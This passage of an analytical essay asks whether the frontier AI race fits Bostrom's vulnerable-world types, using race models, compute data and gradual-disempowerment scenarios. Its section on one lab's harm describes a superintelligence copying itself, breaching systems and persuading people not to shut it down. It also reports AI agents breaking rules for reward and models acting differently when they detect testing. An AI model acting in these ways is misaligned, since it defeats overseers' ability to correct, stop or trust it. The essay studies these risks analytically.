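That threshold is low for the leading companies. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and was approaching $45 billion by May, about 90 times the New York figure. Google, Meta and SpaceX are also far above it if the parent company's revenue counts. Amazon and Microsoft would be too if they trained models large enough to qualify as frontier models.

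Revenue is easy to check, and a revenue threshold spares small firms from rules they can't afford to follow, but revenue doesn't measure danger. A new lab with billions of dollars from investors and almost no customers could train a model close to the frontier and remain under the threshold. A state law also has limited reach over a developer in Beijing. The legal list therefore helps identify whom New York can regulate, but not how many actors are able to take the harmful action.

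### How independent the developers are

Bostrom writes of reducing "the effective number of independent actors" through coordination. Nine companies that always acted together would in effect be one actor. AI developers share so many suppliers and investors that one might suspect they are not fully independent.

Most of the world's AI computing power comes from Nvidia's chips, according to Epoch AI's methodology. Google is the main exception. Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* reports that Google holds about a quarter of all the computing power sold since 2022, and that around three quarters of Google's share comes from chips it designed itself. Rendall and colleagues note that a large share of advanced chips comes from Taiwan, so a war there could set back nearly every developer at once.

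The cloud contracts overlap as well. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* lists Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave as OpenAI's main providers, and Amazon and Google as Anthropic's. OpenAI has since signed deals with Amazon and Google too. Google therefore supplies two of its closest rivals, and it also owns a stake in Anthropic. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic agreed to rent one whole data centre, with the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s, and part of another from xAI for up to $15 billion a year, and that SpaceX also rents capacity to Google.

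These ties make the developers dependent on one another, but there is little sign that they decide together. SpaceX is renting machines to direct competitors, which helps them go faster. A supplier that wanted to restrain its customers would presumably refuse to rent them more. Anthropic and OpenAI each use several providers, so losing one could delay either company but would probably not stop it. No supplier can launch a lab's model on the lab's behalf. Under the rule above, the developers remain separate actors.

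A government could reach many developers at once by regulating the few suppliers they share. Sharing suppliers also exposes all the developers to the same shocks, such as a chip shortage, which can stop them all without any agreement to stop. But each developer still decides separately whether to launch.

### How the number could grow

Bergal, in *AGI in a vulnerable world*, a post for the research group AI Impacts, gave an early statement of the worry that the number might not stay small. She imagines that a very large number of people become able to build unsafe AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people) before anyone can build a safe version. She thought this especially likely under four conditions:

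- Safe AGI is much harder to build than unsafe AGI.
- Progress depends more on software than on computing power.
- The computing power available to individuals grows quickly, and unsafe AGI is a fairly simple extension of existing methods.
- Organisations are bad at keeping their software secret for long.

Bergal observed that large organisations made most of the progress at the frontier, but that smaller teams were close behind and could reproduce impressive results with far fewer resources. Developments after OpenAI released its language model GPT-3 in 2020 support her observation. According to an introduction to AI governance by AI Safety Fundamentals, which runs courses on AI risk, researchers at Huawei released a model of comparable size about a year later. Within roughly another six months, about six developers, including some in South Korea and Israel, had released similarly large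 models.

Cost trends since then give mixed evidence. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026), Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. Artificial Analysis found a similar drop among OpenAI's models, where GPT-6.2 Sol matched the overall score of the earlier GPT-6 Astra at about 15 per cent of the cost per task.

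These figures are for the cost of using a model, not training one. Paying a developer a fraction of a cent for an answer does not enable someone to build the model or remove its safeguards. But if the cost of training a model of fixed ability fell equally fast, a model that costs $1 billion to train today would cost about $77 million in a year, $6 million in two years and under half a million dollars in three, which thousands of organisations could afford.

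Reaching the frontier is becoming more expensive, which counts against Bergal's second condition. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing power and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Very few organisations can pay that. So fewer organisations could be able to reach the frontier, even as more can reach any fixed level below it.

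Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, are the quickest route from a few actors to many. Artificial Analysis found that the best of them trailed the leader by 12 points in October 2026, compared with 3 points on the previous version of its index. The new version has harder tests, so the change doesn't show that open models got worse. Moonshot had not yet released Kimi's weights then, and the best model available to download was 26 points behind.

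Moonshot then published the weights on November 4, as Sebastian Raschka reports in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). This cut the gap to October's leader from 26 points to 12. The gap widened again to about 19 when Claude Fable 5.2 came out later that month. A lead of this kind can disappear quickly if one capable developer publishes or someone steals the weights. Rendall and colleagues mention analysts who think espionage could make any advantage short-lived.

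### How the number could shrink

Other forces tend to reduce the number of actors. Epoch AI suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may be pulling away from the rest. In a deliberately simple illustration, the two together start with 20 per cent of the world's AI computing power and quadruple it each year while the world total triples. Their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches about 80 per cent within five. Epoch doesn't expect this to happen smoothly, because chipmakers may not be able to keep up, but rapid revenue growth gives the two companies the means to outbid others.

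A financial crash could also reduce the number of developers. Wheeler (2026) warns in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* that a bust like those of the railway age could let dominant firms absorb their rivals unless regulators act first. SpaceX's purchase of xAI did not reduce the number of developers, because SpaceX was not already one. A merger between two companies in the top row would reduce it from three to two.

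Governments could reduce the number of actors further. If the United States followed a congressional commission's proposal for a Manhattan Project for AGI and put all the American labs under one programme, those labs would become one actor. If China did the same, the race would have two actors, as Rendall and colleagues already assume. AI Safety Fundamentals points out that mergers and joint research projects reduce the number of "independent unilateralists", actors who could each cause a disaster alone. It also reports the worry that very centralized development might create other dangers, such as AI-enabled authoritarianism.

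This consolidation would move the race closer to the "safe first strike" scenario, which has two superpowers, and wouldn't make it any more like Type-2b.

### When a few actors become many

Adding actors changes the classification only if the new ones can take the same harmful action. A hundred more companies with weak models would not increase the danger of an unsafe superintelligence. The relevant count is the number of actors that can reach the dangerous level of capability, regardless of where the frontier is by then.

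If hundreds of organisations became able to build a system that could devastate civilization with one launch, and they had ordinary motives such as profit, they would be in the same unlabelled cell as the 5,000 biological laboratories described earlier. There is no exact number at which that cell begins, but a practical sign would be that nobody could list all the actors any more. Observers can keep track of nine developers and notice if one breaks a promise, but they probably couldn't do that with 500 scattered around the world.

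If the ability spread further, to individuals and small groups, unusual motives would matter as well and the problem would become Type-1. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to an apocalyptic residual that no threat of punishment could deter. At one in a million, a group of 3 million people with access would have about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one such person. If one attack could cause devastation, 3 million users of a dangerous open-weight model could create a Type-1 vulnerability. If devastation required 300 separate attacks, as it might with "easy nukes", roughly 300 million people would need access. These figures assume that people with access are no more or less dangerous than anybody else, and that everyone who tries succeeds.

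A Type-2b vulnerability also requires each actor to do only slight damage. Spreading a technology to more actors doesn't by itself meet that requirement, and a technology that lets each user kill millions moves further from Type-2b as more people get it.

The same technology could pass through several types. Bostrom notes that some dangerous technologies might at first need specialized equipment, and that several years could pass before an average person could use them. In AI, the length of that period depends on how far the followers are behind the leader. If the leader reaches a dangerous level in January and the first open-weight model reaches it the following January, the problem involves only a few developers for one year. That year is useful only if people use it to build defences. Bergal describes a case where defences fail even though the first AGI is safe, because it cannot protect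 the world from the unsafe systems that others build soon afterwards.

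## Testing whether one lab's action could be enough

The case for calling the race Type-2a depends on two claims. One is that a single developer could devastate civilization by launching an unsafe system, without any contribution from other developers' systems. The other is that rivalry gives ordinary managers a reason to launch such a system early. Researchers have built several formal models of the pressure to launch early, including the one Bostrom cites in note 29, but these models assume that a system could be that destructive. Evidence for that assumption has to come from what AI systems have already done and from arguments about what better ones could do.

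### The model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman; technical report 2013, journal article 2016) models n teams competing to build the first true AI. Each team has a capability, c, which is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and a maximum, µ. Each team also chooses a level of safety precautions, s, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins.

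Only the winner's system affects the outcome. It works safely with probability s, the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely, where e is the team's enmity towards that rival. A team with e = 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with e = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

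Dropping every precaution adds at most 1 to a team's score. That makes little difference if the maximum capability, µ, is 10 and teams are usually several points apart, but it can decide the race if µ is 1.

Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team could gain by departing alone. The answer depends on what the teams know. Suppose everyone knows everyone's capability. The leader would like to be as careful as possible, but if it is too careful, the runner-up can win by taking fewer precautions. Let s be the leader's safety level and d its lead in capability. The runner-up can do one of two things:

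- It can let the leader win. The leader's system is safe with probability s, and the runner-up then gets 1 − e, so this option is worth s(1 − e).
- It can undercut the leader. To get the higher score it must reduce its own safety level to just below s − d. It gets 1 if its system turns out to be safe, so this option is worth just under s − d.

Undercutting is worthwhile if s − d is greater than s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > d/e. The leader can therefore set its safety level as high as d/e (its lead divided by enmity), or 1 if d/e is greater than 1, without being undercut. This matches the paper's result. Teams further behind would have to cut their precautions even more to win, so they have less reason to try.

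Suppose two teams have capabilities of 0.8 and 0.6, and enmity is 1. The leader chooses a safety level of 0.2, so the chance of disaster is 80 per cent. If the leader chose 0.5 instead, the runner-up could win with a level just under 0.3. The runner-up would accept a nearly 30 per cent chance of winning safely, because a rival's victory is worth nothing to it. If enmity were 0.5, the leader could raise its safety level to 0.4, and the risk would fall to 60 per cent.

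If µ is 1, the n capabilities are random points on a line from 0 to 1. They divide the line into n + 1 stretches, each 1/(n + 1) long on average, and the leader's lead is one of these stretches. At full enmity the leader's safety level equals its lead, so the average risk is 1 − 1/(n + 1), or n/(n + 1). That is 67 per cent for two teams, 83 per cent for five and 91 per cent for ten. For three to nine teams, the number of frontier developers in late 2026, it would be 75 to 90 per cent.

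These percentages are based on the assumptions that teams consider losing as bad as a disaster, and that even the weakest team could catch up with the strongest by abandoning its precautions. Risk is much lower if either assumption is relaxed, so the percentages are not forecasts.

Armstrong and colleagues also work out what happens when teams know less. If no team knows even its own capability, each has a 1/n chance of winning. Cutting safety by a tiny amount makes victory slightly more likely, but it also makes disaster slightly more likely if the team was going to win anyway. These effects balance at a safety level of µ/(en), again with a cap of 1. If each team knows only its own capability, its safety level is c/(en − e + 1), capped at 1, so stronger teams are more careful. The paper's formulas give the following chances of disaster when µ is 1:

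| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 10 | 1 | 90% | 91% | 91% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 10 | 0.5 | 80% | 83% | 82% |

Ignorance is the safest condition in every row, which Armstrong and colleagues call surprising. Private knowledge is riskier than public knowledge when enmity is 0.5. But if µ rises to 2 and enmity is 1, two teams face a risk of 33 per cent with private knowledge and 42 per cent with public. With private knowledge, only weak teams take risks, and they seldom win when capability matters a lot, whereas with public knowledge even a strong leader takes risks if the runner-up is close behind.

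In this simplified model, the smallest advantage in score guarantees victory, and losing teams' systems are harmless. Teams can always eliminate the risk by taking enough precautions. They make their choices once, so nobody can learn from an accident or respond to a rival's pause or a new law. Most importantly for the classification, the model assumes that one team's system can cause a disaster for everyone. It can therefore help explain why a lab might gamble with such a system, but it isn't evidence that any lab will ever have one.

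### What later models change

In Emery-Xu, Park and Trager's *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2024), the better performer is more likely to win but not certain to. Races are usually more dangerous when a small lead makes a large difference to the chance of winning. Learning where their rivals stand makes teams compete less if they are far apart and harder if they are close.

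An early draft of that paper, Emery, Park and Trager's *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2022), also let the losers' precautions affect the chance of disaster. The race became more dangerous as the outcome depended more on the losers, because losers tend to be weaker teams that take fewer precautions, and because each team can leave safety to the others. The pressure to neglect safety can therefore exist even when the disaster is partly the joint result of several teams' choices.

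*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) models a contest in which every player finishes a version of the technology and chooses how tightly to restrict it. Looser restrictions make a player stronger in the contest, but everyone suffers a catastrophe if any player crosses an unknown danger threshold. The loosest version therefore determines the risk for everybody. A player who is more careful than the loosest rival gives up strength without making anyone safer, so in equilibrium all the players choose the same level of restriction. How strict that level can be depends only on the player who most wants to win.

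In Polborn's numerical example, players value winning at only a tenth of what they would lose in a catastrophe. The risk of catastrophe depends on how much a small advantage helps. If being 1 per cent stronger than a rival improves a player's odds against that rival by about 3 per cent, the risk is about 7 per cent with two players and 4.5 per cent with five. If the same advantage improves the odds by about 35 per cent, the risks are 42 and 32 per cent. These are the lowest risks the players can sustain in equilibrium, and everyone dropping all restrictions is always an equilibrium too.

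Two players are the worst case here, as long as nobody values victory more than they fear catastrophe, because a small step towards recklessness is more likely to beat one rival than nine. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026), which Polborn later wrote with Bueno de Mesquita and Dziuda, reaches the opposite conclusion about the number of players. In that model, each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety, and with more firms, a larger share of the industry's resources goes to speed. Gan also finds that risk rises with the number of labs, from 53 per cent for two to 75 per cent for three and 81 per cent for four or five. Whether more labs raise or lower the risk depends on the assumptions, so a claim that fewer labs would be safer needs more support than a single model.

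In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, firms may keep racing even when reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explains in an article by the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it stayed in the market, so it might as well try to win. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) makes a similar point about launching early. Suppose a catastrophe is 10 per cent likely whichever of two labs launches. If a lab expects its rival to launch anyway, it faces the same risk either way, and only the prize affects its choice. But if its waiting would persuade the rival to wait, the risk affects its choice too.

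Two recent models differ on the source of the danger. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, the danger comes from the winner, as in the 2013 model, and a state that wins by racing has a 15 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), the danger depends on how far the more capable of two firms has moved ahead of safety research. The firms can watch each other and adjust their speed, which can lead to restraint as well as racing.

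### Taking one lab away

Another way to judge how much a single lab matters is to imagine the race without it. Suppose five labs each have an independent 2 per cent chance of causing devastation. The chance that all five avoid it is 0.98 to the fifth power, or 90.4 per cent, so the total risk is 9.6 per cent. With four labs, the risk is 7.8 per cent.

The missing lab accounted for 1.8 percentage points, almost a fifth of the total. If devastation means at least 1.2 billion deaths, removing that lab would prevent about 22 million deaths on average. A lab with a 2 per cent chance of causing devastation is too significant for Type-2b, which requires insignificant actors.

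The calculation assumes the other labs carry on as before. If the remaining four became more reckless and the risk from each rose from 2 to 2.5 per cent, the total would return to 9.6 per cent. A replacement lab with the same 2 per cent risk would also restore the original total. If the replacement had a 4 per cent risk, the total would be 11.5 per cent, so the departure of a careful lab could make the world less safe.

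Whether rivals would speed up is uncertain. In Gan's model, how rivals respond to a small slowdown by one lab depends on how large the commercial prize is relative to what each lab would keep even if it lost. With three labs, rivals also slow down if the prize is more than 3 times what a losing lab would keep, and speed up if it is less than 3 times. With five labs, the prize must be more than 15 times as large for rivals to slow down. One lab's slowdown could therefore have opposite effects in two industries that look similar from outside.

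Gan's main example considers a much larger slowdown. Three labs race at full speed, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Gan takes this figure from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and treats it as an illustration. One lab then almost stops its capability research, the other two slow down somewhat, and the risk falls to 57 per cent. By Gan's formula, the risk would have fallen to about 61 per cent if the other two had stayed at full speed, so most of the benefit comes from the danger that the first lab no longer creates. One lab matters a great deal in this example, although the same slowdown by all three would cut the risk to 6 per cent.

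Removing a lab doesn't always reveal which lab could do the damage. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, three teams with capabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, full enmity and public information produce a risk of 90 per cent, because the leader is only 0.1 ahead. Removing the weakest team doesn't change the risk. Removing the leader gives the next team a lead of 0.3 and lowers the risk to 70 per cent. Removing the middle team lowers the risk most, to 60 per cent, because the leader is then 0.4 ahead, even though the middle team would never have launched anything.

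In Polborn's model, by contrast, five players are equally reckless, and any one of them could cross the threshold alone. If one is removed, the other four could still cross it. In the example with the sharper contest, removing one even raises the risk from 32 to 35 per cent, because recklessness is more rewarding when there are fewer players.

A lab that says "if we stop, someone else will do it" may therefore be right that stopping would achieve little. But it would be wrong to conclude that its own contribution is slight just because another lab would replace it. In the example with five labs, each would still have a 2 per cent chance of causing devastation by itself, which meets the sufficiency test.

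### How much harm one lab's system could do

The 2 per cent figure is invented, and the classification depends on whether the real figure is close to it. The main argument that one launch could be enough concerns loss of control. Rendall and colleagues describe how a superintelligent system might spread copies of itself through the internet, break into critical systems, steal sensitive information and persuade people not to switch it off. It could harm people without hating anyone, as a by-product of pursuing some other goal, for example by consuming resources they need. None of this requires a second developer to launch a dangerous system.

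Some evidence suggests that current systems already show the tendencies in this story. In August 2026 OpenAI and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published reports on a hacking incident that involved AI agents, OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. Rendall and colleagues cite the reports as evidence that AI systems knowingly violate rules meant to constrain them when pursuing reward. They also cite OpenAI's documentation for GPT-6 Astra as evidence that the most advanced systems can often tell when someone is testing them, and sometimes behave differently as a result. A lab could therefore launch a system that had passed its tests and still be wrong about how it would behave.

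This evidence is more about what AI systems are inclined to do than how much damage they can cause. The hacking incident was nowhere near Bostrom's threshold, and an agent that breaks rules to earn a reward may still be easy to stop. The evidence does make it more credible that a developer can fail to control its own system, but the claim that such a failure could kill a billion people still depends on predictions about much more capable AI.

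Expert opinion also provides evidence, but it is hard to interpret. Gan reports that surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5 to 10 per cent for a catastrophe, while Samotsvety, a forecasting group, put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25 per cent. Even the lowest figure, 5 per cent, would mean about 1 per cent for each of five labs if their risks were equal and independent. But this calculation assumes that a single lab would cause any catastrophe, which is the point in dispute.

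A 1 per cent risk would be more than enough to meet the sufficiency test. Bostrom uses the same figure in his version of Castle Bravissimo, and physicists have applied much stricter limits. Polborn recounts that Arthur Compton, a leader of the Manhattan Project, said he would stop if the chance of destroying the Earth was more than about three in a million. If an event would kill 1.2 billion people, a three-in-a-million risk means 3,600 expected deaths, and a 1 per cent risk means 12 million. Polborn doubts that anyone could have measured the risk so precisely, because the main uncertainty was whether the scientists had chosen the right model. Estimates of AI risk have the same weakness, and nobody can test them by repeating the event.

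A single launch is also much more likely to be enough if AI improves rapidly near the end of the race than if progress stays gradual. If several labs have similar systems, the others' systems might help to contain one that escapes. But in Gan's scenario, AI takes about 15 months to cover the first half of the distance from automating machine learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field, and about 3 months to cover the second half. A lab with a three-month lead would finish when its rivals were only halfway.

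### If no lab has such an ability

The obvious objection to Type-2a is that no AI company can devastate civilization. This is probably true of the systems released so far, since the public evidence falls far short of Bostrom's threshold. Some sceptics also doubt that much better AI would change the world as quickly as its developers expect. Rendall and colleagues report the argument that even brilliant ideas must still go through procurement and production. They also report that Fearon questions whether anyone can usefully define a superintelligence that humans cannot yet conceive of, and they reply that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable.

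If the objection is only that no lab has the ability yet, Type-2a could still apply, because Bostrom's definition refers only to "some level of technology", which may lie in the future. The current race would then be a race towards a Type-2a vulnerability, which is a weaker claim than saying that the vulnerability already exists. Even so, the pressure to launch early could matter now, because labs choose their safety methods and testing schedules before they know exactly which system will be dangerous.

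If the objection is that AI will never devastate civilization, the race isn't a vulnerability of any type, though it could still do terrible harm.

In an intermediate case, AI could devastate civilization, but no single lab's system would ever be enough to do it. Several labs might each weaken the world's defences, or they might supply different ingredients, like Groups A and B in ARCHES. The race would then fit Type-2a only if the labs' abilities were considered jointly, as Bostrom does for murderous regimes. A race that failed the sufficiency test would not automatically be Type-2b.

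## Testing whether the harm is a sum of many small contributions

Someone who wants to put the race under Type-2b has to say who the many actors are and how their small contributions add up.

No author appears to have applied the Type-2b label to a race among AI labs. Writers who discuss Bostrom's ideas tend to place companies in Type-2a. *Civilizational vulnerabilities*, a forum post that summarises his paper, lists Google and Facebook as possible powerful actors in Type-2a and typical citizens of many countries as the actors in Type-2b. Bergal describes arms races as incentive failures among a small number of actors. Still, other authors defend premises that would support the Type-2b label. They argue that labs may raise the danger through many small steps, that millions of customers may be paying for the race, or that the harm may be a slow loss of human influence instead of one disastrous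 launch.

### A commons can have few users

The closest published match to the Type-2b reading is in *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023), which classifies society-wide harms from AI by who is accountable for them. If no single group is primarily accountable, *TASRA* calls the problem "diffusion of responsibility" and compares it to a tragedy of the commons, in which people ruin a shared resource because each gains by using more of it. One of its examples is the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading algorithms from many companies interacted and took more than a trillion dollars off the value of the US stock market within minutes, before people stepped in and reversed the damage.

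The AI race has a similar incentive, since each lab gains from its own speed and shares the danger with everybody else. But a commons problem can arise with only two players. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) sets out the usual argument for racing as a prisoner's dilemma. If both sides hold back, each gets 3 points, and if both race, each gets 2. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets nothing. Racing scores higher whatever the other side does, yet both sides would be better off if neither raced. The paper rejects this as a description of the real choice between states, but the example still shows that two players are enough to create this kind of incentive.

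The category in *TASRA* doesn't require many actors either. Three labs could share responsibility so evenly that none was uniquely accountable. But if one lab knowingly accepted a large risk to the public for profit, Critch and Russell would classify the case as "willful indifference" instead.

### Small steps past a moving baseline

A lab that is about to release a model can assess how dangerous it is, or only its marginal risk, which is how much more dangerous it is than the models people already use. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that many developers increasingly rely on marginal risk, and that they measure it from different baselines, including human performance, the company's own previous model and competitors' models. If the baseline is a rival's model, a lab can justify a release by saying it adds little risk, and that release then becomes the baseline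 for the next lab. Total risk could rise this way without anybody detecting it. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that the practice could easily make overall risk grow exponentially. It says the concern is greatest for open-weight models, because developers cannot recall them.

Suppose the riskiest model on the market has a 0.1 per cent chance of causing devastation. Five labs take turns releasing new models, and each model is a tenth riskier than the one before. After 50 releases, the newest model has about an 11.7 per cent chance of causing devastation, although every lab could truthfully say that it had gone only slightly further than its rivals.

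Two papers give some evidence for parts of this story. *Silent Revision* (2026) compares earlier and later wordings of the frameworks in which labs say how they will handle dangerous models. One company's earlier version said it would not release a high-risk model externally. The later version allows deployment if safeguards reduce the risk to that of a moderate or lower-risk model. Whether this is a weaker promise depends on how well the safeguards work, and the change of wording doesn't show that a rival prompted it. The experiment in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* gives more direct evidence that one player's unsafe choice encourages another's, but this result came from exploratory analyses that the researchers had not preregistered. The experiment also varied only the players' private risk, so it didn't test how harm to outsiders builds up.

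Even if the story is entirely right, it doesn't make the race Type-2b. Each step is small only relative to the risk before it. In the example, the fiftieth release adds about 1.1 percentage points, or almost 13 million expected deaths if devastation means 1.2 billion deaths. The lab is also launching a system with an 11.7 per cent chance of devastating civilization, which easily meets the sufficiency test. Rendall and colleagues think that officials in a future race could come to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind seemed unacceptable. A moving baseline helps explain how sensible people could take such a gamble, but the gamble would be Type-2a.

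The harm might instead accumulate across releases, for example if each one slightly weakened the world's defences. But the 50 small acts would still come from only five actors, and Type-2b requires many actors. Similarly, most of the 70,000 nuclear warheads that existed at the peak in 1986 added little to the danger, but two superpowers had built nearly all of them, and Bostrom bases his main example of Type-2a on their standoff. Counting actors rather than acts is also practical, because a company's leaders can change all of its future releases with one decision, whereas a million drivers would each have to decide to change their habits.

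### How small an insignificant contribution is

In Bostrom's example, a private action saves people a fraction X of their income but devastates civilization if half the world takes it. The example gives a sense of what "individually insignificant" means.

One way to measure a person's significance is the chance that their choice decides the outcome. Suppose nobody can predict how popular the action will be, so every number of takers from zero to 8 billion is equally likely. One person's choice decides the outcome only if the number of others who take the action is exactly one short of half the world's population. The chance of that is 1 in 8 billion.

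Now suppose that the five leading developers face a similar choice, such as whether to skip a slow safety test, and that devastation follows if those who skip it hold at least half of the group's computing power. On Epoch AI's median estimates for the end of 2025, OpenAI had 28 per cent of the group's total, Google DeepMind 26 per cent, Anthropic 19 per cent, Meta 16 per cent and SpaceX 10 per cent. If any number of skippers is again equally likely, and so is every combination of a given size, the chances of tipping the balance are as follows:

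| Actor | Chance that its choice tips the balance |
|---|---|
| OpenAI or Google DeepMind | 30% each |
| Anthropic, Meta or SpaceX | 13% each |
| One person in Bostrom's example | 1 in 8 billion |

Even SpaceX, the smallest of the five, matters about a billion times as much as one person in Bostrom's example. Computing power is only a rough measure of danger, but another measure would have to give a vastly different result to make a lab insignificant. Adding more labs wouldn't make each one insignificant either. Rendall and colleagues mention a 2020 study that found 72 research programmes on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries. If all 72 were equally important, which they are not, each would still have a 1.4 per cent chance of tipping the balance.

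An insignificant contribution can still be morally serious. A 1 in 8 billion chance of causing 1.2 billion deaths amounts to 0.15 expected deaths, which is a lot to accept for a saving of 1 per cent. Bostrom says in a note that people might sacrifice much more to avoid contributing to a harm than to do good. If so, half of humanity might require a larger saving than the 1 per cent or less that he guesses. Each person's contribution would still be insignificant for the purposes of Type-2b, because no individual's refusal would noticeably change the outcome.

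### Customers who pay for the race

A defender of the Type-2b reading could reply that the labs only act on behalf of a much larger group, the customers whose payments fund the next model. Each customer has an ordinary reason to pay.

These customers are numerous and individually insignificant, but paying for a subscription isn't the damaging action. If everyone burned fossil fuel in a very sensitive climate, temperatures would rise without anyone making a further decision. Everyone buying a subscription would make the labs richer, but nothing terrible would happen until a lab decided to train and launch a dangerous system. The payments may not even be necessary, since investors or a government could fund the lab instead.

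But climate change is the model for Type-2b even though drivers buy their fuel from a fairly small number of oil companies. Most of the damage from oil happens when customers burn it, whereas an unsafe superintelligence would do its damage after a lab launched it, regardless of how its customers behaved. If the main danger from AI came from how people and companies used it, those users would count as actors, just as drivers do.

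### A gradual loss of human influence

In 2025 Kulveit and colleagues described a danger of this kind, gradual disempowerment, in which humanity loses control over its future bit by bit, without an AI system seizing power. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026), which criticises the scenario, says it involves changes in three areas. In the economy, AI systems replace human workers and make more of the decisions. In culture, they produce more of what people read and watch, and may exploit people's weaknesses. In politics, they run a state that is efficient but has lost its means of democratic participation. Institutions slowly stop serving human interests, and eventually the change becomes irreversible.

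Critch and Russell's story of a "production web" shows how competition could bring this about:

1. Several technology companies sell software that helps managers make profitable decisions. Managers find that it can do almost all of their work.
2. Companies that automate can act faster and sell more cheaply. Those that insist on keeping human workers fall behind, and most of them fail or automate as well.
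3. Automated companies in mining, construction, freight and manufacturing increasingly trade with one another, until together they can operate with no input from outside.
4. Auditors can't follow what the companies are doing, and even worried board members can't tell whether they still serve people. By the time everyone agrees that they do not, people depend on them for basic needs and cannot shut them down.
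5. The companies use up farmland, drinking water and other resources that humans need.

No single purchase of management software causes this disaster, and each buyer has a good business reason to go ahead. CeSIA, a French AI safety organisation, makes a similar comparison with the 2008 financial crisis, which came from the combined decisions of many institutions. Even if companies, countries and individuals all make sensible choices about AI, and every system works as its designers intended, those choices could still reshape civilization in ways that nobody wanted. Windows on Theory's *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) includes a "hot mess" scenario in which AI turns out very badly without any single event or cause.

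The process could begin while humans are still doing much of the work. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that people will probably compete against teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete directly against autonomous AI. If the humans in these teams let their assistants' output drift from human values but still outperform people working alone, important work will increasingly fail to reflect those values.

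This account fits Type-2b much better than the other two. Many people adopt the technology, each gives up a little influence, and ordinary motives are enough to make them do so. The private gain could be well above the 1 per cent of income in Bostrom's example. For instance, an assistant that saved an office worker one hour in a 40-hour week would free 2.5 per cent of their working time.

It is less clear that the result would meet Bostrom's definition of civilizational devastation. People could lose most of their influence while output kept growing and nobody starved. In the production web story, average quality of life improves at first in almost every country. Even its best ending, though, is a shutdown followed by decades of economic dislocation and possibly famine. That would reach Bostrom's threshold if world output stayed more than 50 per cent lower for over a decade. A peaceful but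 permanent loss of control fits better under the existential version of his hypothesis, which covers both extinction and the permanent blighting of humanity's potential.

Some critics doubt that the process would go so far. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, points out that humans would still own capital after their labour had lost its value. If AI systems earned no wages, all income would go to these owners, and if they did, governments could tax those wages heavily. The more likely result would therefore be a small elite with extreme power rather than everyone's disempowerment. The notes rate scenarios in which all humans lose power despite well-aligned AI as about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. They also argue that coordination shouldn't be too hard, because only a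 few states and large AI companies lead the field.

In *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI*, a commenter speaking for Kulveit and colleagues replies that even if everybody had a fully aligned AI representative, these representatives might not solve important collective action problems in people's favour. A good adviser can tell a company that automation is bad for humanity, but the company may still go bankrupt if it refuses to automate and its competitors don't.

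Part of this dispute is about who needs to coordinate. A few dozen leaders might protect their own power, which supports the prediction that a small elite would keep control. But when *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* tries to construct the most convincing scenario in which everybody is disempowered, it assumes about 20 frontier companies, hundreds of firms that adapt and sell their models, and a public that increasingly wants flattering assistants and avoids unwelcome warnings. Even a sceptic had to assume many actors, as Type-2b does, to make that scenario plausible.

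The slow pace could help or hurt. According to the sceptical notes, people will understand the problem better as it develops and respond in time, perhaps with AI's help. In Critch and Russell's story, the change is so gradual that collective action is hard to start. That story is open to Jedlička's criticism that scenarios of gradual decline include feedback that makes the danger worse but leave out feedback that would slow it, such as political conflict and organised resistance. Workers who lose their jobs, or voters who expect to lose their influence, would probably resist. Resistance might fail, but a forecast that leaves it out will overstate the danger.

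### Few suppliers and many adopters

Gradual disempowerment describes how society adopts AI more than how labs compete. If a careful developer had no rivals and sold a safe, capable assistant to everyone, companies would still have to automate to keep up with one another, and the production web could still form. If several labs instead raced to build superintelligence in secret and sold nothing, nobody would become dependent on their products, but one of them could still launch an unsafe system. Either danger could therefore exist without the other, although racing probably speeds up adoption by making better models available sooner and more cheaply.

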